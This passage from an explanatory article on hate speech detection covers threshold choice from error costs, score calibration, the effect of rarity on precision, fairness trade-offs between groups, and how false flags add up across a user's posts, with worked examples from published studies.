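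*CrisisFake* (2026), also about AI-written text, picks the threshold with the highest recall among those that keep the false positive rate within the ceiling, then freezes it before testing the detector on new data. If no threshold meets the ceiling, it reports none. In the example of 1,000 posts, a ceiling of 1% allows six false positives among the 688 harmless posts. A threshold of 0.95 stays within that limit, but the system then misses 215 of the 312 hateful posts.

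The ceiling does not require calibrated scores, because only their order matters. Its weakness is that the sample may not resemble the posts the system later classifies. *IdeaLens* warns that a threshold set on one kind of text may not keep its false positive rate on another, and it measures the actual rate again in each test. A platform that set its threshold on news comments would also have to measure the rate again before using the detector on rap lyrics.

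### Deriving a threshold from costs

A more principled threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless post and C_FN the cost of missing a hateful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

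(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly flagging a harmless user is four times as bad as missing a hateful post, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19 / 20 = 0.95. If missing a hateful post is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1 / 5 = 0.2. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error, but agreeing on the ratio is still hard.

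In the example, the threshold given by the formula has the lowest total cost of the three compared, under both weightings. When each wrong flag counts as 4 and each miss as 1, the total cost is 302 at a threshold of 0.5, 202 at 0.8 and 227 at 0.95. When each wrong flag counts as 19 instead, the total cost is 1,172 at 0.5, 472 at 0.8 and 272 at 0.95.

The formula also gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies. The default of 0.5 corresponds to equal costs. A threshold of 0.4, which gives the best F1 in the example, corresponds to a ratio of 2 to 3, meaning that a missed hateful post counts as one and a half times as bad as a wrong flag. The F1-maximising threshold for calibrated scores never exceeds 0.5, so an operator who uses it never treats a wrong flag as the worse error. Many published hate speech detectors are tuned for F1, and a platform that uses such a threshold to suspend accounts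 has probably accepted a cost ratio that it never discussed.

Elkan gives a more general formula for cases where correct decisions also have costs or benefits, and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known dataset of loan applicants, the published costs were 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. They should have been equal, because refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted lost advertising income when it removed a harmless post but not when it removed a hateful one.

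The formula requires p to be a real probability, and raw scores often aren't. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling (2006) compared the formula with searching for the threshold that gave the lowest total cost on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). They used decision trees on 12 general datasets, none of them about hate speech. The search gave lower costs on nine datasets and the same costs on one. They attributed its success to the threshold reflecting the data as well as the costs. An operator with enough labelled posts can therefore search for a threshold directly, but has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. With calibrated scores, the operator only has to recalculate t.

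### Checking whether 0.8 means 80%

To check calibration, researchers sort held-out posts into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of posts that are hateful. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high. Suppose a detector gives these results:

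| Average score | Posts | Share hateful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 12% | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 70% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its share of the posts:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072

The ECE of about 7% is low mainly because of the 600 posts with the lowest scores, which the system would not flag at any sensible threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the system flags the 200 posts in the top band. The operator expects 20 of them to be harmless, and 60 are. With costs of 4 to 1, flagging these posts is a mistake, because only 70% of them are hateful and the formula requires 80%.

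Overconfidence of this kind is common in neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested networks on images and on texts such as news articles and film reviews. They calculated ECE from the network's confidence in its chosen class, and typically found values between 4% and 10%. A small network from the 1990s was well calibrated on one set of images, while a much deeper and more accurate one was far too confident. The training penalty described earlier probably explains this. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by making its probabilities more extreme. In one experiment, this phase of training cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

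### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses held-out labelled posts to correct the scores after training. Two common methods work on the log-odds, the total w·x + b that logistic regression computes before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. A neural network produces a similar number, z, in its last step.

Platt scaling replaces z with a × z + b and then applies the same squeezing function. It sets a and b to minimise the penalty on the held-out posts. This b is separate from the classifier's own constant. The method can spread the scores out or pull them together, and can shift them all up or down.

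Isotonic regression fits a step function, whereas Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. It replaces each score with a frequency of hateful posts observed in the held-out data, and never lets the result fall as the original score rises. If 30% of the posts scored 0.6 are hateful but only 26% of an equal number scored 0.7, it merges the two steps and gives both 0.28. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more labelled posts to avoid fitting chance variation.

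Temperature scaling is the simplest. It divides z by a single number, the temperature T, before applying the squeezing function. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the best temperature is typically above 1, which makes the scores less extreme. With a temperature of 2, three posts change as follows:

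| Log-odds | Score before | Log-odds divided by 2 | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system flagged the first two posts before the correction and flags only the first afterwards. The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so the ROC curve and the AUC stay the same, and a harmless post that scored higher than a hateful one still does. Temperature scaling helps an operator choose a threshold, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.94 and leaving the scores alone would have the same effect as a temperature of 2. At a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling changes no decisions, because 0.5 corresponds to a log-odds of 0, which stays 0 at any temperature.

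Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling often reduced ECE more than methods with many more parameters. For one image network, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It helped less on text. On a collection of newsgroup posts sorted by topic, it cut ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.5%. On Reuters news, where ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling raised it very slightly.

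### When recalibration improves decisions

Lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean better decisions about users. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) studied this for hate speech in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. They measured how much more a system's decisions cost than those of an ideal system that knew the true probability for every post, and split this excess cost into two parts.

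One part of the excess cost comes from miscalibration, and it arises only when the score and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold. In the overconfident detector above, the top band has a score of 0.90 and a true frequency of 0.70, and the threshold is 0.8. At costs of 4 to 1, flagging one of these posts has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while not flagging it has an expected cost of 0.7, so the excess is 0.5 per post. If the threshold were 0.6, both numbers would be above it, so flagging these posts would be correct and the same miscalibration would add no expected cost.

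The other part comes from grouping loss, which occurs when a classifier gives the same score to posts with different true probabilities. In the example at the start, 15 of the 100 posts scored 0.85 were harmless. Suppose that 50 of the 100 are plain insults, all hateful, and the other 50 quote an insult, which 35 endorse and 15 condemn. The score is calibrated for the 100 posts together, but the true probability for the posts with quotations is 0.70. At costs of 4 to 1, the system should not flag those 50. That would avoid a cost of 60 from flagging 15 harmless users and add a cost of 35 from missing 35 hateful posts. Recalibration can't achieve this, because it uses only the score, which is the same for both kinds of post.

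Perez-Lebel and colleagues ran six ready-made hate speech models on 14 datasets, including the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and the test sentences of HateCheck. They saved each text's embedding, score and label. They then tried 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, each corresponding to a different ratio of costs, and nine ways of improving a trained model. Five were recalibration methods, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression but not temperature scaling. The other four also used the embedding. One retrained the model's last layer, two trained an additional classifier on the embedding and the score together, and one corrected the scores separately in different regions of the embedding space.

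Recalibration worked well where miscalibration had put scores on the wrong side of the threshold. The estimated excess cost from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. ECE explained very little of it, because it also counts gaps between predicted and observed rates that don't change any decision. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. More elaborate recalibration brought no further benefit, which suggests that isotonic regression had already achieved nearly all the improvement possible from correcting scores alone.

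Recalibration did not reduce the remaining grouping loss. This loss matters most when the calibrated score is close to the threshold, because posts with the same score are then likely to have true probabilities on both sides of it. Retraining the last layer or adding a classifier reduced the cost of errors further, but one of the added classifiers took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Correcting scores by region took much less computing time but reduced the cost of errors less. It would help the 50 posts with quotations only if their embeddings lay in a separate region, and the earlier example of the insult and its reply showed that they may not.

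The costs in these experiments were hypothetical, and the 14 datasets are not independent tests because some were made by merging others. Two of the six models were built for Portuguese and Tamil, while the datasets were largely English. Recalibration probably helps such mismatched models more than it would help a detector that a platform has trained on its own posts. That detector's scores can still become miscalibrated when the posts change, and they need a separate correction if hate speech is rarer in the posts it screens than in the calibration data.

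### The threshold inside the labels

Every rule so far requires posts to be already labeled "hateful" or "harmless". Annotators often rate posts on a scale instead, and researchers choose a cutoff to split them into two classes. One dataset in the experiments just described had a continuous hate score, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues counted a post as hateful if its score was above 0.5.

An earlier study of Parler, a social network with few rules against hate speech, shows how much the cut matters. Schneider, Ghantous and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT*, used 10,121 posts that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. With a cut at an average rating of 3, 31.85% of the posts were hateful. The team doubted that all of these were really hate speech, since many were political attacks that did not target a minority, so it also tried a cut at 4. The published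 error figures imply that only about a tenth of the posts were then hateful. BERT gave these results:

| Cut | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 49% | 62% | 55% |
| 4 | 89% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| 3, with errors on hateful posts weighted more | 75% | 76% | 59% | 66% |
| 4, with errors on hateful posts weighted more | 80% | 63% | 30% | 41% |

The higher cut improved accuracy and lowered precision. Accuracy rose because most posts now counted as harmless and were easy to classify. Precision fell because flagged posts with average ratings between 3 and 4, which can look much like the worst ones, now counted as false positives. For example, if three annotators rate a post 3, 3 and 4, flagging it is correct under the lower cut but a false positive under the higher one.

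Schneider and colleagues chose the weighted model with a threshold of 3, accepting more false positives to miss less hate speech. In their design, a second model identified the target of each flagged post and could set aside posts that attacked no minority. Without that second step, the same choice would leave more users wrongly flagged.

The offensiveness score at which a post counts as hateful also affects reported recall. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested Twitch's automatic moderation on a dataset of posts with offensiveness scores. Recall fell as the researchers lowered this cutoff, because the hateful class then included more subtle posts that the system missed. Calibration does not determine where the cutoff should be. If posts rated 3 or more are labeled hateful, a calibrated score estimates the chance that annotators would rate a post at 3 or more. For someone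 who thinks a post must reach 4 to deserve a sanction, that score would overestimate the chance that the post deserves one.

### One threshold for different groups

The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates for different groups of users. *How AI Fails* (2025) scored posts in African American English and standard American English for toxicity. Most of the standard American English posts scored close to 0, while scores for the African American English posts varied much more. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

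The choice of test posts can account for part of such a gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. In a comparison of sentences that differed only in the group they named, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. Users who write such posts still face the higher rate.

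A gap can arise even when the scores are equally trustworthy for every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An investigation by ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that one such tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its defenders replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, because the measures are tied together. With p as the prevalence in a group:

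false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Suppose a detector has a precision of 80% and a recall of 60% both for posts about immigration, 20% of which are hateful, and for posts about football, 4% of which are hateful. In 1,000 posts of each kind:

| | Immigration | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 40 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 120 | 24 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 30 | 6 |
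| Harmless posts in total | 800 | 960 |
| False positive rate | 3.75% | 0.625% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct on both topics, but a harmless post about immigration is six times as likely to be flagged as a harmless post about the other topic. If precision is equal across topics but the prevalence of hate speech differs, the false positive rate and recall cannot both be equal unless the detector makes no false positives.

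Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, harmless cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should hateful cases. All three can hold only if prevalence is the same in both groups or the classifier makes perfect predictions. The reasoning is short. Let h be the average score of hateful posts and n that of harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, their average over a whole group equals its prevalence:

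p × h + (1 − p) × n = p

This rearranges to n = p × (1 − h + n). If h and n are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − h + n is 0. Then n is 0 and h is 1, so every harmless post scores 0 and every hateful post scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prevalence is nearly equal in the two groups or prediction is nearly perfect.

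*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration within groups is compatible with equal AUC, so despite the theorem, a detector can have trustworthy scores for both groups and rank posts equally well within each. Some gaps in false positive rates can also be reduced. If harmless posts in one dialect score too high because the detector reacts to the dialect's vocabulary, the scores are miscalibrated for that group, and recalibrating them separately would reduce the gap. This requires reliable labels, because if annotators wrongly rated posts in the dialect as hateful, a detector can be perfectly calibrated to those labels and still overestimate how likely the posts are to be hateful.

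An operator could instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the false positive rates. In the example, the threshold would be higher for immigration than for football. Harmless users who write about immigration would be flagged less often, but the system would miss more hate speech aimed at immigrants. Two posts with the same chance of being hateful could also be treated differently. If the scores are calibrated and the costs of error are the same for everyone, the cost formula gives a single threshold. Separate thresholds make sense if a wrong flag does more harm in one group than in another, for example because moderators have already removed many of that group's posts.

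## Why a detector that tests well flags many harmless posts in use

A detector that does well in published tests can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. Hate speech is much rarer there than in the test data, and the harmless posts are often of kinds that were missing from the detector's training data.

### The effect of rarity

The table of 200 posts in the first section described a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Half of those posts were hateful, and 89% of the flags were right. Suppose an operator runs the same detector on 10,000 posts of which 1% are hateful, which is close to what researchers have measured on Twitter. The detector flags 80 of the 100 hateful posts and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags are right, so its precision is 7.5%. Its recall and false positive rate are the same as before, but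 its precision is lower because there are now 99 harmless posts for every hateful one.

A stricter threshold helps. If it lowers the false positive rate to 0.5% and recall to 50%, the detector catches 50 hateful posts and wrongly flags about 50 harmless ones, so about half of the flags are right. The price is that it misses 50 hateful posts instead of 20. With p as the prevalence, the general formula is:

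precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

| Prevalence | Precision with 80% recall, 10% false positive rate | Precision with 50% recall, 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 5% | 30% | 84% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 2% | 23% |

If 1% of posts are hateful, an operator who wants 90% of flags to be correct and accepts a recall of 50% needs a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.056%, or one in 1,800 harmless posts. Checking that a detector meets this rate takes about 45,000 harmless posts, by the earlier standard of 25 expected false positives.

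The same arithmetic applies to spam filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a filter that wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate text messages. If 5% of messages are spam, its precision is 86%, so about one in seven flagged messages is legitimate. The published figures imply a recall of nearly 99%, far higher than that of most hate speech detectors. If only 1% of messages were spam, 55% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

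Research datasets contain a much higher proportion of hate speech than platforms do, partly because researchers search for it, often with lists of slurs. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, 2025) used MetaHate, a collection merged from 36 datasets, in which 253,145 of 1,226,202 comments (20.6%) are labelled as hate speech. In the table above, the first detector has a precision of 67% at about that prevalence and 7.5% at 1%, so a published precision is a poor estimate of precision on a platform unless the prevalence is similar.

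### Correcting a score for rarity

Rarity also changes what a hate score means. A model trained on balanced data, half hateful and half harmless, gives scores that are too high for a platform where hate speech is rare. If the model was calibrated on its original data, the operator can correct its scores by working with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

corrected odds = original odds × [new p / (1 − new p)] / [old p / (1 − old p)]

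A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in balanced data, where the odds that a random post is hateful are 1. At 1% prevalence, the odds for a random post are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11. A post with this score therefore has a 1/12, or about 8%, probability of being hateful.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this kind of correction from Bayes' theorem. In the balanced data, a score of 0.9 was nine times as common among hateful posts as among harmless ones. That ratio is the evidence the score provides. It stays the same on the platform, but a random post there is much less likely to be hateful to begin with.

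The correction greatly affects thresholds. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.8. Applied to the uncorrected scores, that threshold flags posts with as little as a 4% chance of being hateful. To have an 80% chance of being hateful at 1% prevalence, a post needs an uncorrected score of 0.9975. Many detectors give few posts a score that high, so a threshold that reflects how the operator weighs the two errors may miss most of the hate speech.

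The correction requires two main assumptions, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sets out for medical software. The first is that hateful and harmless posts on the platform each resemble those in the original data, so that only their proportions differ. The second is that the original score is a meaningful probability, which an overconfident network's score is not. The operator also has to know the prevalence of hateful posts on the platform, because a score of 0.9 from the balanced model means a probability of 2.6% if the prevalence is 0.3%, but 16% if it is 2%.

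Comparing a detector's AUC on the platform with its AUC in testing partly checks the first assumption. The correction subtracts the same amount from every post's log-odds (4.6 in this example), so it does not change the order of the posts. As *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains, a change in prevalence alone therefore leaves AUC unchanged. If AUC is clearly lower on the platform, the posts themselves must have changed, and the correction is not enough.

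The way developers balance their training data also matters. Some discard harmless examples, while others use SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending existing ones. Liu (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the formula for correcting scores to reflect how common each class really is works after discarding but not after SMOTE, because the artificial examples also change what the rare class looks like. Recalibrating the SMOTE models with Platt scaling on held-out data cut their calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021. The tests used five general datasets and no hate speech. To recalibrate a hate speech detector this way, developers would need held-out posts in which hate speech is as rare as it is on the platform.

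### Chess comments and other unfamiliar posts

Harmless posts cover many subjects that no hate speech dataset includes. In June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content but gave no specific reason, and it restored the channel within a day. Radić suspected that talk of black against white had caused the block.

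*Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether hate speech classifiers mistake talk about chess for hate speech. The researchers collected 681,995 comments from five chess channels on YouTube and ran two classifiers on them: the word-based classifier of Davidson and colleagues, trained on tweets, and a BERT model trained on posts from a white supremacist forum. They then read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Of these, 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and 5.7% were unclear. The wrongly flagged comments typically described White's brutal attack on Black, or Black's chances of blocking White's advance.

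The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, although Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh call it a false positive rate. The actual false positive rates were low. The tweet classifier flagged only 1.25% of all comments, and in a separate sample of 100 of its flags, 87 were wrong. That is roughly 7,400 wrongly flagged comments, or about 1.1% of the total. The forum classifier flagged 0.43%, and 82 of 100 sampled flags were wrong. Both classifiers' false positive rates would look excellent in a published test. Most of the flags were wrong partly because "black", "white" and "attack" are everyday words in chess, and partly because chess fans seem to post little hate speech. The study can't separate the two causes, since nobody labelled the comments that the classifiers did not flag.

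The false positive rate itself can also rise when a detector is used on posts from a different source than its training data. Markov and Daelemans (2021), in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection by Reducing the False Positive Rate*, used Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people, labelled for hate speech, and tweets labelled for offensive language. A BERT model trained on the tweets wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless test tweets, while one trained on the Facebook comments wrongly flagged 21.1%. Some of this increase must come from the datasets being labelled for different things.

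The pattern was different in the other direction, when the detectors were tested on Facebook comments. RoBERTa trained on Facebook comments wrongly flagged 16.0% of the harmless ones, while RoBERTa trained on tweets wrongly flagged only 9.5%. But its recall, calculated from the published averages, fell from about 73% to 46%. An unfamiliar source can make a detector miss more hate speech instead of flagging more harmless posts, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

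To reduce false positives, Markov and Daelemans tested a majority vote of BERT, RoBERTa and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. They gave the support vector machine grammatical patterns, function words and words that convey emotion, so that its mistakes would differ from those of the other two. Under the vote, a harmless post is flagged only if at least two of the three classifiers get it wrong. The vote had a lower false positive rate than either BERT or RoBERTa alone in three of four settings. When the training data was from Facebook and the test data from Twitter, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the harmless tweets, compared with 21.1% for BERT, and recall was almost the same at about 66%.

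That is an improvement, but at 1% prevalence those error rates would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.5%, because harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones. The newer embeddings described earlier perform better on unfamiliar datasets, but a higher F1 on another research collection doesn't show how well they would work when 99 posts in 100 are harmless.

### Newer posts and machine-written text

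Language also changes. The British word "gammon" once meant only ham and is now also a political insult, so a classifier that learned only the old meaning misses the insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and calculated F1 separately for hateful and harmless posts in each year. For most models, F1 fell on the hateful posts and rose on the harmless ones. For example, mT0-large went from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. The paper suggests that models rely on old word associations and fail to recognise new ones.

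The published scores allow another explanation, that mT0-large's F1 changed because hateful posts became rarer in the test. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of 0 on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts depends only on their share of the sample, and it rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. This implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. With those shares, mT0-large's scores correspond to a recall of about 49% and a false positive rate of about 44% in both years, so the model had not got worse.

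The same calculation for GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, gives a recall of about 81% in both years, while the false positive rate rises from about 31% to 36%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the model wrongly flagged more users in the later posts and did not miss more hate speech.

A second experiment avoids the problem of changing prevalence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning, so the label should stay the same. GPT-4o changed its answer for 9.4% of the sentences, FLAN-T5-large for 16.0% and Perspective for 2.9%. A harmless user can therefore be flagged for a sentence that would have passed with an older word. In both experiments, rankings on standard benchmarks did not reliably predict how well models did, as most of the correlations were slightly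 negative and none was clearly different from zero.

Text written by language models is another kind of post that most detectors never saw in training. The nine detectors that Becker and colleagues tested on such text generally did better on it than on text written by people. Perspective, for instance, had an F1 of 0.82 on the machine-written texts and 0.48 on the human ones. But results depended heavily on which model had written the text:

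| Model that wrote the text | Share hateful | F1 of Perspective | F1 of TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors need to adapt to newer models such as GPT-4. GPT-4's writing may well be harder to classify, but these scores can't establish that, because F1 mostly falls as the share of hateful texts (second column) falls. A detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.43 on the OPT texts.

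A language model, GPT-5-mini, produced most of the labels in the replication's new dataset. When the team checked this model against human labels on the original texts, it had labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. If a detector flags a harmless text that GPT-5-mini also labelled as hateful, the evaluation counts the flag as correct.

### One day on Twitter

The best way to measure how a detector performs in practice is to test it on a random sample of posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with tweets from September 21, 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

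On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

The team then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on older academic datasets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Across models and places, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Rarity accounts for part of the drop, because a detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate speech. The 9.4% is therefore far better than chance, but no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

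Rarity is only part of the explanation. Hate speech was about as rare in Nigeria as in Indonesia, yet the best detector for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, against 11.1% for Indonesian. HateDay based its guidelines partly on the definition of hate speech that the Nigerian detector's developers had used. Detectors also did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked. The number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance.

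Offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, so raising the threshold doesn't remove them. Many of the high-scoring neutral tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech, such as a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the conversation. The tweets that detectors missed were more often ambiguous, and a disproportionate share of them attacked political groups.

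Tonneau and colleagues concluded that these detectors are too unreliable to remove posts on their own, and calculated how many tweets people would have to review instead:

share of tweets to review = recall × prevalence / precision

To catch more than 80% of the hate speech, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. With a recall of 80% and the average prevalence of 0.7%, reviewing 10% of tweets gives a precision of 5.6%, so moderators would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one. The made-up detector at the start of this section is therefore fairly realistic, since it flags 10.7% of posts to catch 80% of the hate speech. If moderators reviewed only 1% of tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most places.

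The samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so the results for individual countries are uncertain. Platforms also have private detectors and user information that may improve their results. The language models tested had only 8 billion parameters, and current models are much stronger.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much of the same team, addresses some of these limits. It used 540,000 tweets from the same day and applied Twitter's own policy. HateDay had counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, but Twitter's policy did not list political groups. Under the policy, average prevalence across the eight languages was only 0.29%. The study also tested GPT-5.1, a large OpenAI model that has since been replaced. It caught much of the hate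 speech, but with very low precision. Like the other detectors, it would have wrongly flagged many users if its decisions had been final.

The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets included about half of the hateful ones, so the scores are useful for deciding what moderators should read first. In a simulation, three moderators reviewed each selected tweet, starting with those that scored high and had already attracted likes, replies or shares. With the number of moderators Twitter reported having, this system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages.

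These costs are lower than the 16.6% of revenue that the team estimates it would take to find 80% of all hateful tweets, because two-thirds of hateful tweets attract no engagement in their first ten minutes. The simulation assumes moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review. Its results count the hateful tweets moderators reach, but not the harmless ones they might remove by mistake.

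## From flagged posts to flagged people

Platforms suspend accounts as well as removing posts, partly because a small number of people write much of the hate speech. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) cites a study of Islamophobic tweets in which 6% of the users had sent half of the tweets. A suspension also blocks the harmless posts the person would have written, so wrongly suspending someone does more damage than wrongly removing one post.

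An account gives the system more evidence than a single post does. In *Social Hatred*, Marzea, Israeli and Tsur (2025) ran three detectors on a well-known white supremacist slogan that contains no slur, and got hate scores of 0.03, 0.36 and 0.02. No sensible threshold would catch that post alone, but fifty posts like it from one user form a pattern. To use that pattern, the system has to combine hundreds of scores or embeddings into one decision about a person. It can count the flagged posts, average the embeddings, look at the distribution of the scores, or add information about the people around the user.

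### Counting with two thresholds

Counting is the simplest method. The post threshold t is the decision threshold for single posts, and the user threshold k is the number of flagged posts at which the system labels the account:

label the user if (number of posts with a hate score ≥ t) ≥ k

With k = 1, one flagged post is enough to label a user a "hate-monger". Marzea and colleagues say this zero-tolerance version is often too harsh, because at a post threshold of 0.5, a single post that scores 0.51 triggers the label.

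Raising either threshold protects harmless users, but each change lets different hateful users go unflagged. Suppose one user has written 30 posts that score 0.7 and another has written three that score 0.98. A rule with t = 0.95 and k = 1 flags only the second user, while a rule with t = 0.5 and k = 11 flags only the first.

### How errors add up over 200 harmless posts

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, a user who has written 200 posts, none of them hateful, has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of never being flagged. A zero-tolerance rule, which labels a user after a single flag, would therefore label 87% of such users as spreaders of hate speech.

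A higher user threshold changes this completely. The chance of exactly j false flags follows the binomial formula, in which C(200, j) is the number of ways to pick j posts out of 200:

P(j) = C(200, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(200 − j)

Adding up the chances for 11 flags, 12 flags and so on gives about 7 in a million, so fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless users get more than ten. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

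| False positive rate per post | Average false flags | Users with at least one | Users with more than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | almost none |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 0.0007% |
| 2% | 4 | 98% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 6 | 99.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 10% | 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

As the false-flag rate rises from 1% to 5%, the average number of false flags rises fivefold, while the share of users with more than ten rises about 60,000-fold. The rule looks extremely safe in the 1% row only because that row assumes every harmless user faces the same rate. The earlier examples show why this is unlikely. A detector that reacts to the word "queer", to a dialect or to the subject of immigration repeatedly flags the same people by mistake. If someone's dialect or favourite topic raises their rate to 5%, they have a 42% chance of getting more than ten false flags.

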